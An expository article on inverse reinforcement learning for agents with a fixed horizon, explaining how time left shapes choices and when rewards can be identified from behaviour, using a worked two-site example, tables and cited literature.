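# Inferring what an agent wants when its choices depend on how much time it has left

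## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People, animals and machines that plan toward a fixed end can act differently in the same situation depending on how much time they have left. Someone who declines a long training course a year before retirement might well have taken it at thirty. The course takes effort at the start, and its benefits come over the years that follow. Her refusal alone doesn't show whether she no longer wants the work the course leads to, or wants it as much as she did at thirty but has too few working years left to justify the effort.

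Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer preferences from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the older idea of revealed preference in economics and psychology. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks whose goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down. An IRL method that ignored how many years the woman had left would infer dislike from her refusal, and might wrongly predict that she would also have refused at thirty.

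### Decisions, rewards and time

The usual model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

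At each step, the agent receives a running reward $r(s,a)$ that depends on its state $s$ and action $a$. When time runs out, it receives a terminal reward $g(s)$ that depends on its final state. A running reward is time-homogeneous if $r$ is the same function at every step. The agent can still receive different amounts at different steps because it moves between states.

In a small example, an agent starts at a near site, where it earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays. It can instead travel to a far site, which takes one step and gives a reward of −2. It then earns 3 per step at the far site and cannot return. The terminal reward is zero at both sites. The training course has roughly this structure, with the present job as the near site and the better job as the far one.

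The horizon $T$ is the total number of decisions the agent makes. After $t$ steps it has $k = T - t$ decisions left, and $k$ is called its remaining lifetime. Many models also include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward arriving $i$ steps from now by $\gamma^i$. Models without an end need discounting or something similar to keep the total reward finite. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that a finite horizon already keeps the total finite. Leaving out the discount also avoids building in a preference for early rewards. The two-site example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

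A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Much of the IRL literature lets it depend on the state alone, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does for processes that run forever. With a fixed end, the policy must also depend on the remaining lifetime, so it becomes $\pi_k(a \mid s)$. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper, gives the general reason. Boundary effects can make the best policy over a finite horizon change with time even when rewards and transition probabilities do not, whereas over an infinite horizon the best policy stays fixed.

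Value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state with $k$ steps left. For an agent that chooses perfectly,

$$V_k(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^k g(s_k)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The sum collects the running rewards over the remaining $k$ steps, the last term adds the terminal reward, and the maximum picks the policy with the best expected total. The value of a single action is what it pays now plus the value of wherever it leads, with one step fewer to go:

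$$Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

Backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works toward the first, computes both. The better action can depend on the time left even when the rewards stay the same. With ten decisions left at the near site, staying throughout yields a total of 10, while travelling at once yields −2 and then nine rewards of 3, for a total of 25. With one decision left, staying gives 1 and travelling gives −2, so staying is better.

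### Working backwards from behaviour

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (Kalaba and Bellman, 1963) appeared a year before Kalman (1964), whose formulation later writers usually cite. Kalman asked which measures of performance make a given rule for steering a system the best one. He answered in full for the narrow class of linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control input and quadratic penalties. Within that class, a stable rule is optimal for some penalty exactly when its return difference, a standard measure of how strongly feedback acts on the system, is at least one in absolute value at every frequency. Some stable rules are therefore not optimal for any such penalty, so behaviour can sometimes refute the observer's model.

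Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of wages and the demand for labour over time as one example. In machine learning, Stuart Russell raised the problem in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. The paper gives two algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and a third for one who has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

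Knowing an agent's reward helps predict its behaviour when conditions change. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a pattern fitted under the old rules may fail under new ones. Suppose the government raises the retirement age by five years. A record of refusals by people with one year left does not show what people of the same age will do with six, but a correct estimate of what they gain and lose from the course would. Plain imitation may not need the reward. Skalse and Abate observe that a wrong reward does no harm there as long as the copying goes well.

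More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the reward is the same constant $c$ for every action in every state. Over $T$ steps the agent collects $cT$ whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer sees. (This requires a lifetime of fixed length. If some actions ended the process early, a positive $c$ would make the other actions better.) Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can therefore exclude a constant reward. An agent that cares about nothing may also behave in any way, and by chance it may behave just like an agent with a definite goal.

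Banning constant rewards would still leave other empty explanations. Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent always takes one particular action in each state, a reward that is positive for that action and zero for any other will fit. This amounts to saying that the agent likes doing what it does. Such an explanation is a little harder to give when the agent's choice varies with the time left. If the agent travels when it is at a site with ten steps left but stays when it is there with two, a reward that depends only on site and action cannot be positive for just the observed choice each time. The observer would have to let the reward change with time.

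Ng and Russell called this surplus of fitting rewards degeneracy and used a heuristic to choose among them, favouring a reward that most distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. Linear programming can find such a reward, but the result then depends partly on the heuristic and not only on the behaviour. More data would not remove the ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues define as what remains in the limit of infinite data. A reward is identifiable, in the sense needed here, if unlimited data on behaviour would determine it apart from a constant that no choice can reveal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes IRL as "inherently ill-posed" and reports a shift toward methods that return the whole set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour.

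### What imperfect choices add

A perfect optimiser reveals only a ranking. At its last decision in the two-site example it stays, and it would also stay if travelling paid −1 or −200. An agent that sometimes errs can reveal more, provided its errors follow a pattern. The standard assumption is that it picks better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value:

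$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_k(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_k(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

This is a soft-optimal agent, and $\lambda$ sets how noisy its choices are. The agent approaches a perfect optimiser as $\lambda$ falls toward zero, and its choice probabilities become more equal as $\lambda$ grows.

With $\lambda = 1$ and one decision left, a soft-optimal agent at the near site compares 1 with −2 and travels about 5 per cent of the time. Had travelling paid −1, it would travel about 12 per cent of the time. An observer with enough records can tell these agents apart, and can read off the size of the gap, because dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the denominator:

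$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(b \mid s)} = Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,b).$$

A constant reward also no longer fits all behaviour. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, a constant reward would make it choose evenly at random, so any unevenness in its choices rules that reward out. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the purpose of regularisation, which means adding a term to the objective that keeps policies from becoming all-or-nothing.

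Two versions of the soft-optimal agent are common, and they differ in how the agent treats its own later choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent scores each action as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent accounts for its later randomness and gains from it, because its objective adds $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how spread out they are. Its value is $V_k(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a \exp(Q_k(s,a)/\lambda)$ instead of the plain maximum. The two agents behave the same way at the last decision, where no later choices remain. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the entropy version the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

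The extra information depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Cao and colleagues take $\lambda$ as known, but odds of twenty to one mean a gap of about 3 if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 6 if $\lambda$ is 2. People's mistakes may also follow a different pattern. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to have a fully correct model of human behaviour. That seems right, and it means that the precision in the formula above comes partly from the assumed model.

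Even with a correct model, the agent's choices don't fully reveal its rewards, because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. Suppose an observer sees a Boltzmann-rational agent at the near site only when it has two decisions left. Travelling gives a reward of −2 and then 3, for a total of 1. A trip with a reward of −4, followed by a far site with a reward of 5, would also total 1 and produce the same choices. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns in the general case. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $nm$ unknown rewards. A policy that does not vary with time supplies only $n(m-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so one unknown per state remains.

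Potential shaping changes the reward by adding and subtracting a function of the state in a way that leaves every choice the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through the finite-horizon case, where such a change shifts the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same amount. The differences in value between actions therefore stay the same, and so do the probabilities of choosing them.

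### Three meanings of "terminal"

A terminal state is one in which the process stops. Dismissal from a job might be one. Skalse and colleagues model it as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward. A process with a fixed horizon needs no such state, because it stops after $T$ decisions whatever state the agent is in.

A terminal reward is an amount $g(s)$ that depends on the agent's final state $s$, such as a pension tied to the grade someone holds on her last day at work. It may be zero, and an agent may care about it a great deal purely as a means to something else. Philosophers and writers on AI safety use "terminal goal" for something an agent wants for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. Such a goal need not concern the final state. Someone who enjoys learning for its own sake has a terminal goal, but in an MDP her enjoyment would be a running reward,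 received on every day of the course. Evidence that an agent cares about its final state is therefore not yet evidence about what it wants for its own sake.

### Time left or changed tastes

We can now state the training course example precisely. An observer sees an agent choose differently in the same state depending on how much time it has left. The observer must work out which part of the difference comes from the approaching end and which part comes from what the agent wants.

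Unless the reward is restricted in some way, the observed choices don't determine it. Cao and colleagues show that if the running reward may change freely from step to step, an observer can choose almost any value function over time, as long as it equals the terminal reward at the end, and find running rewards that produce exactly the observed soft-optimal policy. Constant tastes and a shrinking future would therefore explain the woman's choices perfectly, but so would tastes that drift a little every year.

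The problem becomes easier if the observer has grounds to assume that the running reward is time-homogeneous. The reward then still has $nm$ unknowns, but the policy supplies up to $n(m-1)$ numbers for every remaining lifetime instead of only once. An agent whose behaviour varies with its remaining lifetime can therefore reveal more than one whose behaviour stays the same. These numbers may still not determine the reward, since some may repeat what others already gave, and an unknown terminal reward adds $n$ more unknowns. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the reward can be identified in environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance and to terminal rewards that the observer already knows.

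## How planning toward a fixed end makes a state's value depend on the time left

To infer an agent's rewards from its choices, an observer first needs to know how rewards produce choices. For an agent with a fixed end, backward induction explains this. Let $V_k(s)$ be the value of state $s$ with $k$ decisions left. With no decisions left, a state is worth its terminal reward, so $V_0(s) = g(s)$. For each $k \geq 1$, the agent uses $V_{k-1}$ to compute the action values $Q_k(s,a)$, and the state's value is that of the best action, $V_k(s) = \max_a Q_k(s,a)$.

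The running reward $r$ has no index $k$, but the value does, because an agent with one more decision has one more step in which to collect rewards. The extra step can change how the agent ranks its actions only if it is worth more in some states than in others, since otherwise every action would gain equally. For example, an extra year of work is worth more to someone who already has the better job than to someone who does not, so a longer career favours the training course.

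### The two-site example, step by step

At the far site the agent has nothing to choose. It earns 3 per step, so $V_k(\text{far}) = 3k$. At the near site it compares

$$Q_k(\text{stay}) = 1 + V_{k-1}(\text{near}), \qquad Q_k(\text{travel}) = -2 + 3(k-1) = 3k - 5.$$

We start with a perfect optimiser. With one decision left it stays, as before, and the near site is worth 1. With two left, staying gives 1 + 1 = 2 and travelling gives −2 + 3 = 1, so it stays again. With three left, staying gives 1 + 2 = 3 and travelling gives −2 + 6 = 4, so it travels. With four left, staying gives 1 + 4 = 5, because the agent would travel one step later, and travelling at once gives −2 + 9 = 7. Each further decision adds 3 to both totals, so travelling stays ahead by 2.

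For a soft-optimal agent, Cao and colleagues also start from the terminal reward, but they replace the maximum at each step with the maximum-causal-entropy agent's logarithmic formula, known as a soft maximum. With $\lambda = 1$ and one decision left, the near site is worth $\ln(e^{1} + e^{-2}) \approx 1.05$, and the agent travels about 5 per cent of the time, as before. With two decisions left, staying is worth 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 and travelling is still worth 1, so the agent travels with probability $e^{1}/(e^{2.05} + e^{1})$, or 26 per cent, and the near site is worth 2.35. The same calculation gives the next two rows of the table.

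| Decisions left | Travel (both agents) | Stay (perfect) | Value (perfect) | Stay (soft) | Value (soft) | Chance of travelling (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 26% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.35 | 4.42 | 66% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5.42 | 7.19 | 83% |

A Boltzmann-rational agent would instead travel 5, 27, 73 and 88 per cent of the time. It leaves slightly more often because it places no value on keeping a choice open, and only the near site offers a choice.

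### Why the end stops mattering further back

The soft agent's probability of travelling does not go on rising toward 1. Write $p_k$ for this probability with $k$ decisions left. The softmax rule gives $p_k = \exp(Q_k(\text{travel}) - V_k(\text{near}))$, and therefore

$$V_k(\text{near}) = 3k - 5 - \ln p_k.$$

With one more decision, staying is worth 1 plus this amount, or $3k - 4 - \ln p_k$, and travelling is worth $3(k+1) - 5 = 3k - 2$. Staying minus travelling comes to $-2 - \ln p_k$, so the odds of staying against travelling are $e^{-2}/p_k$. Since $1/p$ is always one plus those odds,

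$$\frac{1}{p_{k+1}} = 1 + \frac{e^{-2}}{p_k}.$$

Setting $p_{k+1} = p_k$ gives the limiting probability, $p = 1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86 per cent. Each additional decision left shrinks the distance between $1/p_k$ and its limit by a factor of $e^{2}$, roughly 7.4. With five decisions left, the probability is within half a percentage point of its limit.

The penalty for the trip and the terminal reward affect only this recursion's starting value, $p_1$. Far from the end, the agent is in effect choosing between travelling now and travelling a step later. Either way, it incurs the penalty and will almost certainly finish at the far site, so waiting reduces its total reward only by the difference between 3 and 1. For a general noise parameter $\lambda$, the limit is $1 - \exp(-2/\lambda)$.

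If the trip paid −20 instead of −2, a perfect optimiser would travel only with at least twelve decisions left, and the soft agent's chance of travelling would reach 66 per cent at twelve decisions left instead of three. Its limit would still be 86 per cent. If the original agent instead received a bonus of 10 for ending at the far site, it would travel 99.9 per cent of the time at its last decision, 88 per cent with two left and 87 per cent with three, approaching the same limit from above. The fixed end therefore noticeably affects choices only near the end, though a large penalty for travelling can extend that period considerably. An observer who saw only agents with forty decisions left could not tell a trip that pays −2 from one that pays −20.

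The informative choices can also be hard to observe. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer needs many finite lives to learn a time-dependent policy, whereas one long record can be enough if the agent lives forever. In the two-site example, even many lives may not help if they all start early. A soft-optimal agent that starts at the near site with ten decisions left is still there with two left in fewer than one in two million lives. An observer would get this evidence much faster from agents that start at the near site late in life.

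### When policies become stationary in general

Mathematical results about this levelling-off are called turnpike theorems. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains that the name comes from how the best path over a long but finite period looks when plotted. It resembles a map of a motorway with an entry ramp at the start and an exit ramp near the end.

*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) proves the general result for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, where the proof is fairly simple. Each round of backward induction shrinks the difference between any two value functions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so $V_k$ approaches the value of the endless discounted problem whatever the terminal reward. Every inferior action there falls short of the best one by at least some margin $\Delta$. Once $V_k$ is within $\Delta/2$ of its limit, the remaining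 error is too small to make an inferior action optimal. If each state has a single best action in the endless problem, the agent takes that action at every decision except possibly a fixed number at the end. If two actions tie, the agent's preference between them may continue to depend on the exact number of decisions left.

The same shrinking happens with the soft maximum, because it never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. A discounting soft-optimal agent's probabilities therefore also converge, but they approach their limits gradually, whereas a perfect optimiser reaches its final policy exactly. Ties don't prevent this convergence, since the soft agent takes tied actions equally often.

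Without discounting, values may grow forever, as $3k$ does at the far site, and so never approach a limit. Piunovskiy instead requires that the gain from one more decision, $V_{k+1}(s) - V_k(s)$, eventually become the same in every state. The perfect optimiser in the two-site example meets this condition by the fourth decision. The gain is always 3 at the far site, and at the near site it is 1 for each of the first two decisions, 2 for the third and 3 after that. When the condition holds, an agent far enough from the end makes only choices that maximise its long-run average reward per step. In the example that means travelling, which averages 3 per step, against 1 for staying.

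Piunovskiy also gives two properties that together guarantee the condition: the best long-run average is the same from every starting state, and the policies that achieve it don't lock the agent into a cycle of fixed length. The two-site example has both, since an agent can average 3 from either site and ends up staying at the far one.

If the second property fails, the time left may matter however much remains. In Piunovskiy's counterexample, an agent has a stock of units, which we can think of as units of time, and may act until the stock falls below zero. In one version, the first action gives a reward of 2 and uses two units. The second gives 2.2 and uses either two or three units, with equal probability. The first gives more reward per unit on average (1 against 0.88), and the agent takes it whenever an even number of units remains, except at zero, where only the immediate reward matters.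 With an odd number, one unit would otherwise go to waste, so the risk of using an extra unit matters little and the second action is better. This alternation continues for any size of stock, though the second action's advantage at odd numbers shrinks, from 0.2 with three units left to 0.1 with five and 0.05 with seven.

Many long tasks probably do not cycle in this way, and researchers often rely on the policy settling down. For instance, *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* uses finite-horizon calculations to approximate a long-run rate of energy extraction, on the grounds that the effects of the end become negligible in long sequences.

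### Putting the clock into the state

If the time left becomes part of the state, the policy no longer needs its index. The agent's state might then be "at the near site with three decisions left", and every action reduces the number of decisions left by one. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) do the equivalent by pairing each state with the current step, so that they can treat finite-horizon problems as a special case of ordinary ones. With a horizon of ten, the two-site example has twenty such states in which the agent can act. A perfect optimiser follows one fixed rule across all twenty, travelling from the near site if at least three decisions are left.

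Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) describe the same device in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey of games with very many players, but note that keeping the index can be simpler. An agent with a fixed end can compute its values one at a time, working backward from the last. In an endless problem, the same unknown value function appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent has to find a function that satisfies it.

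The two descriptions are equivalent for the agent, but the observer has to be more careful. An IRL method that treats the enlarged state like any other state may assign one reward to staying at the near site with three decisions left and an unrelated reward to staying there with seven. This drops the assumption that the reward is time-homogeneous, often unintentionally. The observer can restore the assumption by requiring that the running reward not depend on the time left.

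### Learners that cannot see the clock

So far the agent has known how much time it has left. Suppose instead that it starts at the near site equally often with one, two, three or four decisions left, and that its policy can depend only on the site. It earns 2.5 on average whether it always stays or always travels at once, and no fixed probability of travelling does better. An agent that knows how many decisions are left earns 3.5 on average. If the agent without this knowledge settles on travelling, it will travel even at its last decision, and an observer who believes that it knows the time left may conclude that it enjoys the journey.

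Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such an agent must also learn the values by trial and error. Many learning methods use bootstrapping, which estimates an action's value by adding the reward just received to the current estimate of the next state's value. At the time limit there is no next state, so the learner uses the reward alone. A learner that cannot see the clock applies both kinds of update to states it cannot tell apart, and ends up with an inaccurate average. The time limit looks to it like a random chance of stopping that depends on its own behaviour. For example, the starting state seems to end the episode one time in $T$ if the learner stays there for a whole episode of $T$ steps, but never if it always moves away at once.

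Their smallest example is nearly the two-site example in reverse. An agent can wait for nothing or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. It should wait until its last decision and then jump. Pardo and colleagues give waiting forever as the best that a clock-blind agent can manage. (With exactly two steps, jumping with probability one half would do slightly better and earn a quarter on average, but from three steps on they are right.)

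In a second example, the agent has three steps to move around a grid where one goal is worth 50, another is worth 20, and each move gives a reward of -1. The learner with a clock stayed put when both goals were too far away, while the learner without one set off for the nearer goal even when it could not arrive in time. The best policy on this grid does not need a clock, so the mistake came entirely from the muddled updates during learning. Methods that wait for the total reward of a whole episode avoid this error, but without a clock they still cannot learn to jump at the last moment.

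In a third example, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time but carries a 10 per cent risk of a crash that ends the episode. A learner that could see the time left adjusted its risk-taking to both that time and its position, whereas one that couldn't see it could adjust only to its position. The second learner also picked up different, inferior habits depending on the random seed used for training.

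Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the time left to its input significantly improved its performance and stability. When future rewards were not discounted, PPO without this input often failed badly. In a pole-balancing task, the learner that saw the time left correctly estimated that a state's value falls as time runs out, while the learner without it gave the same estimate throughout. In a hopping task, the learner that saw the time left threw itself forward at the end to gain distance, although it would have fallen had the episode continued.

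Whether that last leap is a mistake depends on the task. A designer may cut training into short episodes only to give the agent varied experience, while wanting behaviour that continues indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues therefore let the learner add the estimated value of the next state even when the time limit interrupts the episode. A hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps. An agent's planning horizon can thus differ from the length of its recorded episodes.

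### Deadlines, discounting and moving windows

Hajishirzi's lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, list a fixed horizon and discounting as ways to keep the total reward finite. Of the two, only the fixed horizon makes the policy depend on the time left. An agent that discounts an endless future faces the same situation at a given site now as it will in a hundred steps.

Suppose the agent in the two-site example lives forever and discounts by $\gamma$. Staying for good is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and travelling at once is worth $-2 + 3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A perfect optimiser leaves immediately if $\gamma$ is above 0.6 and never leaves if it is below. Osband and Van Roy compare discounting to a finite horizon of the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and in this example the match is exact. If $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the two values are $h$ and $3h - 5$, the same totals that an agent with $h$ decisions left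 would get by staying throughout or by travelling at once. At the threshold of 0.6, $h$ is 2.5, which lies between two decisions left, when the agent with a deadline stays, and three, when it travels.

Discounting can therefore make an agent behave forever as though it had only a few steps left. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for any such effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. If the reward for the trip were −20, an immortal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would never take it, even though it would have unlimited time at the far site to recover the loss.

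An agent with a moving window plans a fixed number of decisions ahead and ignores everything after that. The window moves forward with the agent, so the end it plans for never gets closer. With a window of two, a perfect optimiser stays at the near site forever, and with a window of three it leaves at once. Its choices, like those of the discounting agent, do not depend on the date, and the two-site example alone is not enough to distinguish the two agents. If there is also a real deadline, the agent ignores it until it falls within the window. A soft-optimal agent with a window of three would still travel 5, 26 and 66 per cent of the time with one, two and three decisions left, but with more decisions left the probability of travelling would stay at 66 per cent instead of rising to 86.

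Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call an agent time-consistent if, on reaching a situation, it always does what it had planned to do there. They prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as it ages. A fixed deadline meets this condition because dates before the deadline always count fully and dates after it never count. Exponential discounting also meets it, and is the only time-consistent scheme in which a reward's weight depends purely on how far away it is. A moving window does not meet it, because a date just outside the window counts for nothing today and fully tomorrow.

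In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits. With a planning window of two steps, the agent always prefers to wait one step and collect then. At the next step, the window has moved forward, so the agent makes the same comparison again and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially waits only a limited time, and an agent with a fixed deadline and no discounting collects at its last decision. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

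An agent with a fixed deadline can therefore act differently at different times without changing its mind. With three decisions left at the near site, the perfect optimiser travels, but it correctly predicts that it would stay there if it had only two left.

Some consistent schemes produce the opposite trend. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers weights that fall as a power of the date, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. It finds this somewhat plausible for people, who at age $k$ seem rarely to plan more than about $k$ years ahead. Suppose an immortal agent at the near site weights a reward at date $t$ by $1/t^2$. It will stay on the first three dates and travel on the fourth. This agent becomes more willing to make the trip as it ages, whereas an agent nearing a deadline becomes less willing. Yet both have the same running reward, and neither ever departs from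 its plan.

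## What choices at different remaining lifetimes reveal about rewards

The calculations so far derived the agent's choices from known rewards. An observer has to do the reverse and infer the rewards from the probability of each action at each remaining lifetime. Suppose the agent is soft-optimal in the maximum-causal-entropy sense, and the observer has unlimited records and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the noise parameter $\lambda$ and the terminal reward. (An unknown terminal reward would add ambiguity.) The running reward is then the only unknown, and whether the observer can find it depends on whether it may change over time.

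### If the running reward may change with time

The softmax rule gives $\lambda \ln \pi_k(a \mid s) = Q_k(s,a) - V_k(s)$. Writing out $Q_k$ and solving for the reward gives the formula of Cao and colleagues. In it, $r_k$ is a running reward that may differ from one remaining lifetime to the next:

$$r_k(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi_k(a \mid s) + V_k(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s'), \qquad V_0 = g.$$

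The policy determines only the first term on the right, so the observer can choose any numbers for $V_1, \dots, V_T$. These numbers are the agent's real values under the resulting rewards. $Q_k(s,a)$ then equals $V_k(s) + \lambda \ln \pi_k(a \mid s)$, and its soft maximum over the actions is $V_k(s)$ because the probabilities add up to one.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ remaining lifetimes, there are $Tnm$ rewards to find. The policy supplies $Tn(m-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $Tn$ free values, one for each state at each remaining lifetime. Watching the agent over a longer life doesn't help, since each additional lifetime adds another $n$ free values.

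In the two-site example, the observer could set every value to zero. The reward for each action would then be the logarithm of its probability. The agent has only one action at the far site and takes it with certainty, so the reward there would be zero. At the near site, the reward for travelling minus the reward for staying would be −3 with one decision left, −1.05 with two, 0.65 with three and 1.58 with four. Under these rewards, the agent never looks ahead and gets nothing from the far site. It likes the journey itself when it has plenty of time, and comes to dislike it as the end approaches. These rewards fit the choices exactly as well as the true rewards do.

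Economists knew before machine learning researchers did that a single policy leaves the reward undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the proof to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the most general finite-horizon result so far, which also covers continuous states and actions. Ignoring situations that never occur, two time-varying rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, where the potential may depend on the time left.

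### Holding the running reward fixed

Now suppose that the running reward is time-homogeneous. The same relation then reads

$$r(s,a) - V_k(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') = \lambda \ln \pi_k(a \mid s), \qquad k = 1, \dots, T,$$

with the same $r$ in every equation. Each remaining lifetime contributes $nm$ equations, one for each action in each state. It also brings in $n$ new unknowns, the values $V_k(s)$, but no new rewards. Every lifetime after the first therefore adds $n(m-1)$ more equations than unknowns.

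With one lifetime, the observer has $nm$ equations for $nm + n$ unknowns. With two, the observer has $2nm$ equations for $nm + 2n$ unknowns, so there are at least as many equations as unknowns when the agent has two or more actions. However, some of the equations are always redundant, because the constant cannot be recovered.

### The two-site example in reverse

Two lifetimes are enough in the two-site example. Let $d(k)$ be the log-odds of travelling from the near site with $k$ decisions left, $\log\frac{P_k(\text{travel})}{P_k(\text{stay})}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this equals $Q_k(\text{travel}) - Q_k(\text{stay})$.

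One more decision adds one more step at the far site to the value of travelling, so

$$Q_{k+1}(\text{travel}) = Q_k(\text{travel}) + r_{\text{far}}.$$

The value of staying becomes the near-site reward plus the value of being at the near site with $k$ left. That value is a soft maximum, which we can write as $Q_k(\text{stay}) + \ln(1 + e^{d(k)})$. Hence

$$Q_{k+1}(\text{stay}) = r_{\text{near}} + Q_k(\text{stay}) + \ln\big(1 + e^{d(k)}\big).$$

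Subtracting this from the equation for travelling and rearranging gives

$$d(k+1) - d(k) + \ln\big(1 + e^{d(k)}\big) = r_{\text{far}} - r_{\text{near}}.$$

Every term on the left side of the equation can be calculated from the agent's behaviour. With one decision left, the agent travels 4.7 per cent of the time, so $d(1) = -3$. With two left, it travels 26 per cent of the time, so $d(2) = -1.05$. The left side is then −1.05 + 3 + 0.05 = 2, which equals the far site's reward of 3 minus the near site's reward of 1.

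The last decision gives the other missing number, the reward for the trip minus the reward for staying. This difference equals $d(1)$ because no running rewards follow the decision and the terminal reward is zero at both sites. The observer now knows that, compared with the near site's reward per step, the far site's is 2 higher and the reward for the trip is 3 lower. Setting the near site's reward to 1 recovers the original rewards of −2 for the trip and 3 for the far site. Setting it to 0 would give −3 and 2, and an agent with those rewards would make the same choices at every remaining lifetime.

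What an observer can learn about rewards depends on how many decisions the agents have left. If the observer sees only agents with forty left, the share who stay, $e^{-2}$ or about 14 per cent, shows that the far site's reward is higher by 2, but the penalty for the trip remains unknown. Agents making their last decision reveal that penalty relative to staying, but nothing about the far site.

If the noise parameter $\lambda$ is not 1, the right side of the equation becomes the reward difference divided by $\lambda$. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ learns the rewards only as multiples of it, but the expression should still have the same value at every $k$.

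Later lifetimes can therefore test whether the reward has stayed constant. If it has, each further pair of lifetimes should give the same estimate of the difference as the first two. The table shows what the left side of the equation would be for five agents that start from the same example.

| Agent | Lifetimes 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rewards | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
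| Near site pays 2 instead of 1 in the last two decisions | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Plans at most three decisions ahead | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Boltzmann-rational, constant rewards | 2.05 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.13 |
| Trip pays 0.5 less with each decision that passes, ending at −2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The agent whose liking for the near site grows late in life correctly fails the test. The agent that plans at most three decisions ahead also fails, although its rewards never change. The Boltzmann-rational agent fails by a smaller margin because the observer used the wrong model of its mistakes. Replacing $\ln(1 + e^{d(k)})$ with the larger of $d(k)$ and zero gives exactly 2 for this agent at every lifetime. A failed test therefore shows that the agent's rewards change or that the observer is wrong about how it chooses, but it doesn't show which.

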